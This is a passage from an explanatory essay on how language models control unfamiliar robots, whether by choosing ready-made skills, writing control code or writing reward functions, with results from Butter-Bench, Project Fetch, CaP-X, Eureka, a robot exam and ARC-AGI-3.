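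General learning ability also contributes, especially in handling objects. The network without web training scored 0% on the transfer test, even though web training taught the arms nothing about motors. Varied robot training also made human videos useful for training a robot whose gripper looks nothing like a hand. In both cases, general knowledge seems to help a robot recognise objects and understand the task. Learning which commands produce a given movement still takes practice with that body or a similar one, unless the robot comes with software that hides the differences between bodies.

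Parada told The Next Web that DeepMind wants to build an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot" (*Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*). In practice, transfer between similar bodies could make such a layer work on many robots, because so many industrial robots are arms with grippers. For an arm like an elephant's trunk, engineers would probably have to start with a good simulator and a new round of training.

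## Language models given an unfamiliar robot

Large language models are a useful test of a general learner because they learn mostly from text, images and code and have no body for their priors to match. If one can operate a robot it has never used, a learner can make at least some progress with new equipment without having evolved or trained with it. That result wouldn't separate the effect of general capacity from that of culture, though, because the models' training text includes robotics manuals and a great deal of other people's code.

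How well a model does also depends on how much of the work the robot's existing software takes over.

### Three ways to fetch a ball

Suppose a model has to get a four-legged robot to bring back a ball. The simplest way is to choose among skills the robot already has. The model receives a photo and a map, picks a command like "turn left 30 degrees" or "walk to this point", and receives a new photo before picking the next.

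The model could instead write a program that does the steering. A basic rule is

turning speed = k × angle

where the angle is how far the ball is to one side of the robot. If k is 2 per second and the ball is 20 degrees to the left, the robot turns left at 40 degrees per second and slows down as the ball comes into line. The program can repeat this calculation many times a second without consulting the model.

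In the third route, the language model designs the training of a separate controller, often by writing a reward function, a formula that scores each attempt. The formula might add points as the ball gets closer to home and subtract points when the robot falls. A reinforcement learning program then runs the controller, a neural network, in simulation and adjusts it to score higher.

| Route | What the model does | What existing software does |
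|---|---|---|
| Choosing skills | Picks each command from photos and a map | Plans the path, avoids obstacles and moves the legs |
| Writing code | Writes the steering rule and connects it to the camera | Recognises objects and turns speeds into leg movements |
| Designing training | Writes and revises the reward function | Simulates the robot and trains the network that moves the legs |

A language model that writes code or designs training controls the robot indirectly. Selecting skills is closer to direct control, although the robot's software has reduced the job to choosing among a few commands.

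### Choosing ready-made skills

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this route at Andon Labs with a small wheeled robot that had a camera, a distance sensor and a tray, but no arms. A model could drive the robot a set distance, turn it, send it to a point on a map or back to its charger, take photos, exchange messages with people, or wait. The researchers chose a simple robot so that the test would measure the model's decisions rather than the quality of the software that moves the robot.

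The six tasks are all parts of delivering butter. In the planning task, the robot had to reach the kitchen in stages of no more than 4 metres. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, using the same commands as the models, without knowing the tasks or the room layout beforehand.

| Percentage of trials completed | Find packages | Identify the butter | Plan a route | Notice someone has left | Wait for pick-up | Whole delivery | Average |
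|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 95 |

Two of the tasks, noticing that someone has left and waiting for them to take the butter, depend mainly on social understanding. Excluding these, Gemini 2.5 Pro still averages 55%, compared with 100% for the humans. The models often chose points in a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% for planning to luck, because repeated failures made the robot drift around a corner until it was close enough to the kitchen. In another task, Claude turned the robot 45 degrees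 right and then 90 degrees left twice, lost sight of the packages and gave up.

The models also lacked some basic information about the robot's body. During testing, one tried to take the robot down stairs, and models began to avoid stairs only after the researchers told them that the robot had wheels.

Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for robots, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence that robot training doesn't help, because Gemini ER 1.5 may have started from a smaller model. The sample is also small. With five attempts per task, one more success raises a task's score by 20 points. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones might do much better, as they have on other robot tests.

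### Writing control code

In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers with little robotics experience spent a day programming four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. The company randomly divided them into two teams of four and let only one team use its model, Claude (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Both teams started with the manufacturer's hand controller. They then had to connect their computers to the robot's sensors, write their own program for driving it, and program it to find and fetch the ball on its own.

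The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, because some online information was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, abandoned the easiest method, and made progress only after a hint from the organisers. But it was faster at writing a driving program and tracking the robot's position. With only two teams, some of these differences may have come from who was on each team.

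Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. Claude's team came closest, with a robot that could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model they used, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. By June 2026, a newer model could do them. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks three times with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Plugging in the laptop may have removed one of the choices that had slowed people down, but it can't account for most of the difference.

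Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball but then pushed it badly. People using the hand controller had fetched the ball after some practice, because they could see it going off course and correct the next push. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was physically capable of the task. Anthropic ran both tests on its own models, and Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved low-level control of the robot's movements.

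*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models depend on functions people have already written. Twelve models, the newest from late 2025, wrote programs for simulated robot arms to carry out seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object between two arms. Each task had 100 trials in each condition. To lift a red cube with high-level functions, a model only had to call a few of them in the right order. With low-level functions, it had to write the code that found the cube in the camera image, worked out its position and used another program to calculate the joint angles.

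The models' average success rate fell as the researchers took away the high-level functions. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote programs using the same functions as the models. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, which no model matched with a single program. The comparison favored the people, because they could test and fix their programs first. The researchers then built a system that let models revise their code after seeing the results, reuse functions from earlier successes and combine several proposed programs. This system matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

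The models did worse when they saw camera images between attempts than when they saw only the text output of their programs. They did better when another model described the images in words. Language models seem to have their own priors, which suit text better than pictures of a robot at work.

The skill also transferred from simulation to a real arm. Fu and colleagues trained a small model by trial and error on simulated tasks. Its programs then lifted a real cube in 84% of 25 trials, compared with 24% before the training and 92% for a human expert's program. But even with the low-level functions, ready-made software calculated the joint angles, as in *Open X-Embodiment*.

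Some newer systems combine writing code with choosing skills. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), coding models write and improve a collection of robot tools, and a model then picks one tool at a time, looking at the result before picking the next. In earlier systems, the finished program made all later decisions, so it could deal only with problems its code checked for.

### Designing the training of a controller

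By writing a reward function, a model can shape movements that it could never specify itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of each task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what a reward can measure. For turning an object in a robot hand, one of its reward functions had this form:

reward = 0.5 × rotation score + 0.3 × distance score − 0.2 × speed penalty

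The rotation score rises as the object approaches the target angle, and the distance score rises as the fingertips get closer to the object.

GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions at a time. A reinforcement learning program trained a controller with each one that ran, and GPT-4 then used a written summary of the training to revise the best one. The researchers ran this process five times per task, with five rounds each time, so each task involved up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 reward functions.

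The experiment covered 29 tasks and 10 simulated robots, including a drone, walking robots and several hands. On 83% of the tasks, controllers trained with GPT-4's rewards did better than those trained with rewards written by experts. The training settings favoured the experts, because earlier researchers had tuned them for the experts' rewards. However, the system kept the reward that scored best on the measure the researchers used for the final comparison. It also tried 400 versions, which few experts would do.

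In the hardest task, a simulated five-fingered hand learned to spin a pen repeatedly. The controller trained first on turning the pen to random positions, then on the spinning sequence. Controllers trained on only one of these stages couldn't complete a single spin. GPT-4 did not control the fingers directly and would have been far too slow to do so.

*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) measured how much a trained controller can speed up a task. Language models wrote programs that used exact information about the simulation to open a gift box with two simulated arms. The researchers then used 1,000 successful runs to train π0.5, a predecessor of the π0.6 robot model. π0.5 had to rely on cameras and joint readings, and training raised its success rate from 0% to 53%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 achieved by controlling the arms step by step. But π0.5 finished a task in about two minutes,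 while Claude took about 29.

### When the model chooses the route

In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let language models decide for themselves how to control a robot. The full exam has 1,156 simulated tasks and 47 robots. Eight models attempted a core set of 456 difficult tasks, including catching a ball and assembling a fan.

In the Standard version, a model receives only what the robot's sensors detect and usually can't start again, but the simulation pauses while the model computes its response. In the Realtime version, the simulation keeps running. In the Privileged version, the model can read the exact state of the simulation and start again any number of times. The three best models, all from 2026, scored as follows.

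| Tasks solved | Standard | Realtime | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 31.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 7.4% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 9.3% | 42.7% |

The columns cover different sets of tasks, which hides part of the effect of time pressure. On the 54 tasks with both a Standard and a Realtime version, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the simulation waited and 17 when it didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5.

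These scores would be higher on a typical set of tasks, because the researchers left out most of the tasks they judged easy or that another GPT-6 model had already solved. Each model also had only one attempt at each task in each version. The scores also depend on the software through which a model works. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tasks through OpenAI's Codex but only 22% through Anthropic's Claude Code. Wang and colleagues compared the models only with each other, so their results don't show how far the models are from human performance.

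Unlimited restarts helped GPT-6 Astra more than exact information about objects did. In a separate experiment with 391 of the tasks, it solved 28% with ordinary sensors, 45% when it could also look up the exact state of every object, 53% with unlimited restarts, and 68% with both. Failure rates rose most for precise work between the Privileged and Standard versions. Across all eight models, they rose from 34% to 80% at assembly stages, but only from 23% to 35% for placing an object.

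The models changed their approach to suit the conditions. In 61% of sampled Standard attempts, they controlled the robot directly, sending a short series of movements and then checking the sensors. In 97% of sampled attempts at the Realtime version, they used a program, which could react while the model was still thinking. Models trained a controller in only 6 of the 1,489 sampled attempts.

The main exception was a soccer task in which each model had to control two humanoid robots joint by joint, with no walking software. When the researchers supplied a graphics processor, a reinforcement learning library and an example of training, the models trained a controller in 17 of 20 Standard and Realtime attempts and won four matches. Without these tools, the models wrote walking programs by hand and won none of 20. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a trained controller and lost 3–13 with a handwritten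 one.

This is the exam's clearest example of a language model gaining control of unfamiliar actuators. However, the two versions differed in several ways, and nobody knows which difference mattered most. In the Privileged version, some models also won without the training tools, but only by reusing the opponent's walking network.

### Unknown controls without a body

Anyone learning to use an unfamiliar machine has to find out what its controls do. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with a set of games instead of a machine. François Chollet, who proposed the octopus thought experiment, designed the test and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it.

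The foundation describes the rules in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo an action or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to work out both by trying things. The score for each level is roughly

(actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where a fairly efficient first-time human player took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

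When the test was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

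Better memory therefore accounts for much of the higher score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports later compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

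The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models with each other, but the Provider Adapter may be fairer for comparing them with people, because a person doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. With this harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. It recorded in its notes which cell to click for each effect, much as Beth used a map to get around town. This is strong evidence that a language model can learn what simple controls do from very little experience.

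The games leave out most of what makes a body hard to control. The foundation kept the controls few and simple so that the logic would be the hard part. A key is either pressed or not, so the player never has to control force, as a robot must when it grips an egg. Nothing happens until the player acts, so the player doesn't have to allow for delays or stop a fall. The player also gets no information by touch.

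Mistakes also do no damage, whereas in the first Project Fetch an organiser had to grab the robot after Claude's team told it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot exam gives a rough idea of how much such omissions matter, since Astra solved fewer tasks when the simulation kept running and nearly twice as many when it could start again.

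### Does indirect control count as transfer?

When a language model chooses from a robot's ready-made skills, it decides what the robot should do, but other people have already worked out how to control the actuators. Choosing well is therefore little evidence about whether the model could control new ones.

A language model controlling a robot step by step is like a person in their first hour with a strange machine, when every movement takes thought. People then speed up because practice changes their brains. A language model's network normally doesn't change while it works, so the model can't make movements automatic this way, but it can get a similar benefit by training a second network to control the robot. Designing this training is therefore the approach most like human motor learning. Writing code is more like engineering, which is also part of human generality. The models in the robot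 exam could switch between approaches, as people do.

Whether this counts as transfer depends on what is supposed to carry over. The language model transferred knowledge of how to produce a controller, though the soccer controllers still had to be trained to walk. That knowledge is enough for Yudkowsky's purpose, but it doesn't show that the language model itself could control a new body in real time.

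The model also deserves credit only for the part of the work it did.

| Test | What handled the actuators | Transfer to new actuators? |
|---|---|---|
| Butter-Bench | The robot's own software | No |
| Project Fetch | The robot's own walking software | No, only to a new machine's sensors and commands |
| *CaP-X*, low-level functions | Model-written code and a ready-made joint calculator | Partly |
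| *Eureka* | A network trained with the model's rewards | Yes, in simulation |
| Soccer, with training tools | A network trained by the model | Yes, in simulation |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Nothing, as there are no actuators | No, but it tests the exploration that transfer needs |

Both clear successes depended on a simulator that someone else had built for the robot. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns that most robot demonstrations involve specific tasks in specific settings, and that nobody should assume the results transfer to other tasks or settings until that has been shown. For a harder test, researchers could give a model a real robot with an unusual body, unlabelled motors and no simulator. The model could use any method, and the researchers would count the hours of practice and the broken parts before the robot did anything useful.
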